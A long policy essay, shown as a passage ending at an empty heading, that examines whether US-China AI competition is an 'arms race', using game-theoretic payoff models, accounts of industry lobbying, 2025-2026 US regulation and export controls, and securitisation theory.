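Companies do most of the work of building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the real race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle agrees that the leading companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, but she calls it misleading to say their countries are in the same kind of fight. The companies spend enormous sums on data centres, but this is not military spending, and most of it would probably continue even if China disappeared from the market.

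Governments are also involved, however. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines* recall that in private, President Biden's senior officials brought every conversation about AI back to China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes how President Trump postponed an order on voluntary government reviews of new models in May 2026, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that. Trump signed a weaker version in June. When a government relaxes its safety rules because of a rival, the race is more than commercial, even if private companies build everything.

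An arms race also needs a reaction from the other side. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found little public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also found less secrecy and looser technology controls than during the nuclear arms race, and noted that Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. Alibaba is a company, so its plans do not show that the Chinese state is racing, though a secret state programme would leave few public signs. On present evidence, frontier training is a commercial race that at least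 one government treats as a contest between nations.

### AI across an economy

AI used in hospitals, farms and offices fits the definition of an arms race least well. Economists call AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity, because it has uses in almost every industry. A hospital in Chengdu loses nothing if a hospital in Ohio uses AI to diagnose patients faster.

Countries can still gain or lose a great deal from how quickly they adopt a technology. Scharre gives the example of the industrial revolution, when output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890 but rose by only 7% in Russia. By 1900 Europe produced 62% of the world's manufactured goods, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of its land. So competition to adopt a technology can determine which countries dominate others, though this takes decades rather than months.

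An AI race can also have more than one leader. Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that Washington measures leadership by computing power, market value and benchmark scores, while Beijing looks at how widely industries and public services use AI. Each could be winning by its own measure. Scharre told Rodriguez that a lead of six to 12 months between American and Chinese laboratories means nothing to a military that is five or ten years behind in using the technology. This is a good reply to the claim that a few months' lead could decide a war, unless AI also speeds up military adoption by designing the equipment and training the people.

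### The case against the term

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. They warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They did not dismiss the idea of a race, since research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced ambitions for global leadership, but they looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Heather Roff went further in *The Frame Problem* (2019), writing that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries" (quoted in Scharre).

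Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. This fits AI better than "arms race" because it does not require runaway spending. Scharre worries most that militaries that believe they are racing will skip tests. For example, a US Marine Corps V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed in April 2000, killing 19 service members, after the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic problem that caused the crash. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival. Militaries would probably still skip tests without a race, though perhaps less often.

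Arbel and Tokson make the strongest case against the idea that an AI race can have a winner. They argue that AI has no finish line, and that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, permanently disabling it or threatening it with annihilation. They add that anyone who wants that should say so openly. They also argue that the leader's progress helps its followers advance. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

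The lack of a finishing line is a good objection to calling AI development a "race" but a poor one to calling it an "arms race", because no particular number of battleships would have made Britain or Germany the final winner either. The argument that leaks erode leads is better, but it applies more to ideas than to factories. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few companies and countries have kept their leads in advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft for decades.

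They also say that talk of a race between countries can start one, but they give no example of a Chinese decision that American talk caused. They propose that the United States instead lead by making AI that is more useful, reliable and safe. This keeps the competition but changes how success is judged, which American policymakers may accept more readily than cooperation for its own sake.

The critics in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge anthology (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), disagree about what should replace the arms race framing. Verity Harding, a former head of global policy at DeepMind, accepts that countries will compete over AI but thinks the framing encourages nationalism and leaves out middle powers such as Britain. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she prefers a comparison with the Space Race, in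 which she says diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into a system of rules. The comparison is awkward because Harding denies that AI has a finishing line. The White House also compares AI to the Space Race but draws the opposite lesson, that America won that race and must win this one.

Martha Lane Fox, a digital entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, would rather compare AI with aviation, where companies and regulators made flying safe by learning from accidents together. This model is useful for AI in medicine or transport but less useful for loss of control, because they had decades of crashes to learn from, while people might not recover from the first serious accident with a superintelligent system.

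Turobov describes something more like a network than an arms race. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies converged on goals such as accountability and data protection but used different methods to reach them. The researchers had expected the bodies to split along geopolitical lines. This is evidence that cooperation continues despite the rivalry. But endorsing transparency is easy, and none of those goals requires the United States or China to train a less powerful model.

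Some critics keep the word "race" but replace "arms". Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) propose "geopolitical innovation race" in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*. PEASEC, their research group in Darmstadt, describes a middle ground where security, profit and status motives mix and governments seldom take the chances they have to cooperate. The term is clumsier than "arms race" but more accurate about frontier models.

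### The reply: rivals react, and the weapons are real

Geist (2016) argued that militaries had already turned AI into weapons, and that some of the riskiest of these do not select their own targets. On this view, the arms race is something to manage, and AI researchers can help by monitoring weapons technology and talking informally with their counterparts abroad. Many scholars take a position in between. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but agree that a wider technology race could include an arms race in military applications.

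Critics of the term "arms race" can't assume that it always favours faster development, because people can accept the term without wanting to win. Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and concludes that a détente based on AI arms control is needed. The Americans and Soviets signed arms control treaties because they agreed that they were in an arms race, and a government that doesn't believe it is in one may see little reason to negotiate.

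Calling AI competition a security dilemma instead of an arms race does not change a country's incentives, and the country still has to decide whether to race. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's argument that building weapons is sometimes a state's best choice, even when its rival will respond, and sometimes a mistake.

### A two-player example

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or to restrain their AI development. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both race, each gets 2, since they have spent more without gaining a lead. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives the higher payoff whatever the rival does, by 4 to 3 if the rival restrains and by 2 to 1 if it races. So both race and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had restrained.

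The model can also include a probability p that, if either country races, people lose control of the resulting system and each country loses L = 10. This lowers each country's expected payoff by pL.

| What the two countries do | Payoff if p = 0 | Payoff if p = 0.05 | Payoff if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3.5 for the racer, 0.5 for the other | 2 for the racer, −1 for the other |
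| Both race | 2 each | 1.5 each | 0 each |

At p = 0.05, racing is still always the best reply. A country that races gets 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival restrains itself, and 1.5 instead of 0.5 if its rival races. At p = 0.2, the best reply is to do whatever the rival does. A country gets 3 by restraining itself and 2 by racing if its rival shows restraint, but 0 by racing and −1 by restraining itself if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, since neither country can do better by changing course alone. Restraint becomes the best reply to restraint when pL exceeds 1, the extra point a country gains by racing alone. With L at 10, this happens when p exceeds 0.1.

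A leader who sees only a contest between states is using the p = 0 column, however dangerous the technology really is. There, "if we don't, they will" is a sound reason to race, but at p = 0.2 it is sound only if the other side really will race. Taking the danger into account does not always change the decision, since racing is still the better choice at p = 0.05. The result depends as much on L as on p. An L of 10 is only about three times the gap between racing alone and falling behind, and someone who thinks extinction is far worse than that would choose a much larger number. At L = 50, even a 5% risk makes mutual restraint stable.

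Mutual restraint is not guaranteed even when it is stable. If the rival restrains with probability x and p = 0.2, restraint is worth 4x − 1 on average and racing is worth 2x, so restraint is better only if x is above 50%. In general, x has to be above 1/(pL). Inspections could help by giving each country good reason to believe that the other is restraining.

One government's frame alone can undo this. Suppose the true risk is 20% but one government believes it is 5%. That government will race whatever the other does. The other government, which estimates the risk correctly, then does best by racing too, and both end up with a payoff of 0.

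The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer independently created a 20% chance of disaster, two would create a 36% chance, and a country that joined the race would get −1.6 instead of the −1 it gets by staying out. Staying out would then be the best choice even against a rival certain to race.

### A larger model and three risks

Roussel and colleagues use a more detailed model to ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest. Each of two countries either pauses, which makes its own system safe, or races and accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. The result depends on how far ahead one country is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how harmful an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

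They find four possible situations. In "Preemption", both countries race because they fear the rival's lead more than the catastrophe, as at p = 0.05 above. "Trust" has two stable outcomes, as at p = 0.2. In "Safe Harmony", the danger is so great that each country pauses whatever the other does. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. This last situation has no counterpart in the simple example, where the countries are equals.

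Their formulas show how much harm a catastrophe would have to cause for pausing to be rational, and the thresholds are low for an event that might kill everyone. If two rivals are equal, the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, mutual pausing becomes stable once the harm exceeds about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At about 8.9 times, it becomes best to pause even if the rival races. If the technology is moderately uncertain, these figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing gives a less reliable advantage.

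The model probably overstates the benefits of pausing. In the model, a country that pauses runs no risk from its own system and can still win, in which case its safe system prevents the catastrophe. In the simple example, a rival that races creates the danger whatever the other country does. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. At that figure, the simple example also has two stable outcomes, but a country would have to be more than 67% sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until people can build it safely, though readers can check the algebra themselves.

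Roussel and colleagues also argue that countries increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a moratorium more likely. They have good evidence about the American public, 64% of whom said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. For governments, they rely mainly on the safety summits, institutes and American executive order of 2023 and 2024. Trump has since cancelled that order and ridiculed warnings about AI killing everyone, so the US government, which matters most to the model, may now see loss of control as less harmful than it did.

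Rendall and colleagues identify three risks of racing: being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control. Neither model includes the second. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each expect to win a war. A country that feared a rival's sudden breakthrough might attack first, and tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would make this more likely. They also give reasons why war might not happen, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. Even a modest risk of war could change the choice, however. If racing brought a 5% chance of losing control and another 5% chance of a war in which each side lost 10, the expected loss would reach 1 and a country would no longer gain by racing alone.

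They use the third risk to argue against Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. For that to happen, they argue, the country would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then persuade or force Beijing to accept its rules, and its government would have to care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They think the Trump administration has shown little sign of caring that much, though a lead would still be useful to a government that did.

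Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even with rivals, as the United States did in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But in the payoff example, better safety also makes racing more attractive. If shared research cut p from 0.2 to 0.05, two countries already racing would each gain 1.5 points, but two that had held back out of fear would now have a reason to race.

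## How the race with China became a standard argument

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology and defence circles noticed the plan immediately. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding noted in 2018 that the phrase "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 two years later.

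Since then, people have used the race to argue for military contracts, for leaving AI companies unregulated, and for both cutting off and expanding chip sales to China.

### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

Technology companies first used the argument defensively. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Defence officials used the argument for a different purpose. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked private companies to work with the military on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures evidently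 cover a narrower range of spending than Scharre's figure of $5 billion.

In its final report in 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former head Eric Schmidt, argued that the United States "must win" the competition with China and that China's progress "should concern all Americans". To that end, the commission recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

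The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls in October 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that earlier restrictions had targeted particular firms, while these targeted the computing power behind frontier AI as a whole. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review, people in Washington worried in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI, but later worried mainly about China.

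According to Transformer, three further ideas spread among officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. These ideas make up most of the final contest story. By this reasoning, slowing China down was as valuable as speeding America up, and the easiest way to slow China was through chips.

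### DeepSeek and "Winning the Race"

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". On 21 January Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

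People could use R1 to argue for opposing policies. DeepSeek had relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. Opponents of the controls could argue that the rules had failed and had led Chinese engineers to learn to do more with fewer resources. Supporters could reply that the first rules had allowed the H800, so the rules needed to be stricter.

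In May 2025 a Senate committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", where lawmakers worried that the American lead was eroding fast. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) grouped the hearing with two other events that month, a global ban on Huawei's AI chips and Trump's chip deals in the Middle East, as signs that the rivalry was turning into a contest between blocs. The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, in July, and declared in the first line that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It proposed removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially for the military.

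By then the meaning of "winning" had changed. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If neither country is about to reach AGI, there is less reason to keep chips from China. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than China learning to make its own. Two administrations therefore used the same race to justify opposite policies on chips.

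### How companies promoted the story

The fullest account of the industry's role is a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the Transformer article's writer, who draws on it in that article. They collected cases in which companies and investors invoked China, and noted what each was asking for at the time.

| Speaker | Claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
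| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as the US on AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake the US economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
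| A website funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | California's bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill, which required safety tests before release |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI had to prevail over "CCP-built" AI | More data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |

The proposed remedies closely match the speakers' business interests. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission to the White House and invoked it in every proposal, including the one on copyright. The New Yorker reported that an American official who looked into Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America called it "an open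 secret" in Washington that mentioning China helps get almost any proposal through.

This is good evidence that companies used the argument when it suited them, but weaker evidence that they persuaded anyone. China's 2017 plan gave officials a reason to worry independent of lobbying, and a company can win a contract by having the best product. Contracts, donations and shared careers show that companies had access to officials. Measuring their influence would require cases where an official changed position after hearing the argument from a company.

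The critics also have financial backers. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on China. It therefore supported both the case for containment and an attack on the story behind that case, so its funding is a poor guide to who is right.

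Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a May 2025 paper. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he called the story of a race for global dominance largely "a fiction", since "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". He limited this claim to the story's stronger forms. China does compete with the United States in AI, so his argument depends on what the Chinese government is competing for.

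### The security concerns behind the argument

Some of the people who shaped the chip controls had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. WIRED traced the policy to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford before working for the National Security Commission on AI. Their central worry was that an authoritarian government could use advanced AI against its own people and its neighbours. That worry is reasonable even if China is not racing towards AGI. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* points out that Beijing regards AI as a driver of "comprehensive national power" and is building it into surveillance and the armed forces, and ordinary AI is enough for both.

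Wang told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that brings new technology into its armed forces fastest and most effectively. His company stood to gain if Congress agreed, but Scharre's history of the industrial revolution also supports the idea that adoption determines who dominates.

However, the narrower worry about Chinese drones and surveillance supports only a narrower policy. It gives the United States grounds to deny China chips for those purposes and to equip its own forces well, but no reason to skip safety tests on a chatbot or to expect permanent defeat if a Chinese laboratory builds a better chatbot. Advocates who draw those conclusions have to assume that the race is something like a final contest.

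One speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* said that some people on both sides sincerely see a race, and that the United States does well when it has a competitor, as it did against the Soviet Union. But the speaker denied that the race drives most American policy, and thought Americans rely on the idea because it is simple.

### What China's government is pursuing

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. China's chief economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term suggests broad usefulness more than a machine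 that matches human abilities. Transformer, which assembled this evidence, adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, as it would need to do to build AGI by the American method.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer calls Chinese companies' investment a fraction of what Western laboratories spend, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu makes the gap look larger, because Alibaba has announced $53 billion, though that is still small beside the hundreds of billions that American companies are putting into data centres. Chinese researchers disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao argue that a larger language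 model would not be enough, because AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

The absence of centralised computing power is better evidence than the wording of the plans, because a government would leave a secret project out of its public documents but would still have to obtain the chips. The evidence suggests that the Chinese state wants to lead in using AI and is keeping AGI open as a possibility. This could change, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

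Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes three objections to the race story in *Beyond the AI Race*. It leaves out how much the two countries share, including supply chains, researchers and open-source software. It rewards speed, so governments tell each other less about dangers. It also creates mistrust, because each side starts to see the other's precautions as hostile. Xiao gives the example of a malfunctioning AI system that looks like a deliberate attack when officials have very little time to tell the difference.

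Her third objection is the most persuasive because it holds even if both countries are racing. The first is weaker, since Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914 and still built battleships against each other. Xiao proposes small steps, such as exchanges on how to test AI for safety, joint exercises on system failures, an agreed vocabulary and a channel for reporting incidents. She does not ask the two governments to stop competing or to sign a major treaty.

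At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just after *Winning the Race* came out, a Chinese participant said that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed by Samm Sacks, but it describes a plausible way American rhetoric could weaken caution in Beijing.

### Civilisations and the "Yellow Techno-Peril"

Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI race with China is racialised, meaning it draws on ideas about race even when nobody mentions race. She analysed the language of articles she selected from daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023, while working on a timeline of arms race rhetoric for the AI Now Institute.

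McInerney found that much of the public discussion of the AI race presents the rivalry as a "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's phrase for the cultural conflicts he expected after the Cold War. In July 2023 an American air force general, Richard Moore, said that the United States was a "Judeo-Christian society" with a moral compass, and that "not everybody" has one. The journalist Craig Smith traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of Chinese citizens' "docility". If the conflict is rooted in culture, governments have little to negotiate about. McInerney also notes that Huntington's picture is gendered, presenting the West as modern, active and masculine and other civilisations as passive and feminine.

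The second, older source is the "Yellow Peril", a name for Western fears of invasion or domination from Asia. Scholars call the later mixture of anxiety and fascination about Asian technology "techno-Orientalism". In the 1980s the fear focused on Japanese cars. Two autoworkers in Detroit beat Vincent Chin to death in 1982, blaming him for lost jobs, though Chin was a Chinese American draftsman with no connection to the Japanese car industry. McInerney calls the present version "Yellow Techno-Peril". She connects it with the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022, in which 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

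The quotations show that prominent people talk this way, and Moore's is hard to read as a point about technology policy. They do not show how common such talk is, because McInerney chose the articles by hand and did not compare them with coverage of other rivals, such as Russia. The 88% figure also needs a comparison with how prosecutors treated researchers of other backgrounds who had similar ties to China, since a campaign against Chinese espionage would probably charge many people of Chinese heritage even if prosecutors were fair. McInerney also seems mistaken in finding echoes of racist biology in Scharre's comparison of automated warfare to animals that evolve in response to each other, because Scharre was describing how weapons escalate.

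McInerney's argument is easier to test than Ali's claim about "White Crisis" because it concerns specific statements about one country. She accepts that criticism of the Chinese government's authoritarianism is legitimate, but she objects to treating Chinese people as extensions of that government. Anyone who wants tight chip controls can share that objection.

### The argument that regulation means losing

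Today, people most often invoke the race with China to argue against regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the moratorium did not become law. Its supporters said the country would lose to China without it. A lobbyist quoted in Lawfare complained that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down".

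Sacks argued that America should avoid rules because China would never restrain its own companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), by contrast, quotes a speaker in Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 who treated China's many rules as the reason to avoid them, cautioning senators against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Both claims can be true, because the Chinese government could regulate what chatbots say without limiting how powerful they are, but a speaker who uses both should explain which kind of rule they mean.

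In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He does not dispute the metaphor of a race, but asks whether deregulation would make a country safer even if the race were real. He finds three assumptions behind the claim that it would: that a lead gained through speed will last, that rules seriously slow companies down, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the protection given up.

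Abiri challenges the expectation that a sprint will produce a lasting lead, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. However, scores also bunch together when every model approaches the top of a test, and a 2% gap cannot be converted into a lead in months.

He argues against the second by saying that clear rules attract investment and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". The research he cites mostly concerns environmental rules, and its findings are more modest. One review found that such rules had generally small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. By analogy, AI rules might encourage safer models without making them more capable.

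A better reply is to calculate how much of the lead a review would use up. Suppose American laboratories lead by six to 12 months and the government reviews each new model for 30 days before release. If all work stopped during the review, it would use up about 8 to 17% of the lead. But the company can keep using the model internally and training the next one. If every release comes 30 days late, the public lead shrinks by 30 days in total, not 30 days per release, unless the company needs income or feedback from one model to build the next.

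On the third assumption, Abiri expects deregulation first to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then to spread the means to make biological weapons, and finally to lead companies to deploy AGI they cannot control. This is the most important part of the case, but it conflicts with the first part. If Chinese models are only months behind, American rules alone would delay a dangerous capability by only a few months. That delay could be valuable if governments used it to prepare defences. Lasting protection would need similar rules in China, which brings back the question of cooperation.

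### Licensing by a government that wants to win

Events in 2026 tested Abiri's claim that the race works as an argument for deregulation. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model highly skilled at hacking, which alarmed banks and other institutions. On 21 May Trump postponed his order on government reviews of new models hours before the signing ceremony, as Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reported. He signed a second version on 2 June. The signed order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* found it almost identical to the leaked text of the first, except that the review period was cut from 90 days to 30.

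The order expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had permission for a broad launch. Officials finished the "voluntary framework" for such reviews in early August and kept it secret.

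*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that this is licensing because the government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and companies that might refuse have seen what happened to Anthropic. In a later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. The Center for American Progress opposes Trump but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It also points out that the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February, so a wish to punish one company may explain part of what happened.

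A government can believe wholeheartedly in the race and still restrict its own companies when a model frightens it, which counts against the strong version of Abiri's thesis. National security language makes such restrictions easier, because officials who think of a model as a weapon have a reason to control who gets it. The Commerce Department used the same kind of power against Anthropic that it had used to keep chips from China.

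The evidence better supports a weaker version of the thesis, that the race may have influenced the form of regulation more than the amount. Trump cited China when he rejected the first order, and the next one had a review period a third as long. A president who has promised not to slow the industry also has a reason to prefer private pressure to a public law, though an administration might want secrecy for many other reasons. The result is far from the clear, predictable rules that Abiri recommends, so it provides little evidence about whether such rules would help innovation.

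Critics of the controls also cited the race with China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the controls could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. In August, Conner's think tank still said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a clear lead. A few weeks of delay had not visibly eroded that lead, though two months is too short to measure slower damage.

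By September the leaders of those three companies supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump rejected it, arguing that the United States was competing with China. Altman and Amodei had both spent years warning Washington about Chinese AI, and the president was now using that warning against them.

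## Security language and the comparison with nuclear weapons

Once officials treat AI as a matter of national security, they can take steps that would be hard to justify for an ordinary product, such as the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the standard account of how an issue acquires this status, a process called securitisation.

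### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitisation begins when a speaker with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a valued object, usually a state, and proposes measures that break the normal rules of politics. An audience must then accept that the threat justifies those measures. If it does not, the speaker has made only a securitising move, the theory's term for an attempt at securitisation.

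Suppose a minister tells parliament that an enemy could paralyse the country's ports by switching off their foreign-made cranes, and asks for power to seize them without compensation. The minister is the speaker, the country is the threatened object, parliament is the audience and the seizure is the exceptional measure. If parliament orders a routine inspection instead, the cranes remain a matter for port managers. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) describes a similar uncertainty about whether an audience will accept a security claim about AI. American officials call Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware a security threat, but European firms that have had good experiences with it may not agree.

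The theory explains how people come to treat something as a threat to survival, not whether they are right to do so. The cranes, for example, might really have a hidden switch. Buzan and his colleagues still preferred to keep most issues in ordinary politics, because treating an issue as an emergency cuts short debate about drawbacks and alternatives, even when the danger is real.

### Securing the nation or securing humanity

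Security language can also be about protecting humanity rather than a single state. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments so often fail to act on dangers to humanity. He examined ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In his account, attempts to secure humanity fail when the great powers do not agree that everyone is in danger and that this matters more than their rivalry. Appeals to national security usually hinder these attempts because they favour military strength and secrecy, while a danger to everyone calls for mutual restraint.

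After the Second World War, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans still had theirs, and the plan failed. Governments had more success in limiting biological weapons, ozone depletion and, in part, the spread of nuclear weapons.

The ten cases differ too much to separate the effect of language from that of interests. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but no state had a substitute for the bomb. The Soviet refusal would have made sense however anyone had described the danger. Sears's distinction is therefore more reliable for interpreting an argument than for predicting whether it will succeed.

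Critics have used the distinction against Aschenbrenner, who uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times in his essays. They argue that his essays help create the race he predicts, because a state that believes its survival depends on AI supremacy will race even without a serious competitor. They also doubt that such a government would use its lead to be cautious, since the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed. They find his case against pausing circular, because he rules out a pause on account of the rivalry with China and then supports a national project on the grounds that a pause is not an option.

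Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that he expects researchers to solve alignment within months if they have a comfortable lead. If he is right, it makes sense to worry more about China than about AI itself, and his choice of words follows from a belief about engineering. Others accept much of the criticism but think national security officials may be the only people who can persuade a sceptical Republican administration to act on AI risk at all. Sears also defines the failure to secure humanity as including a failure to reduce the danger, which makes such failures dangerous by definition, so the critics still have to show that national security language causes them. The charge of circularity holds up better, because the only evidence required is the essays themselves.

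### Deterrence between AI powers

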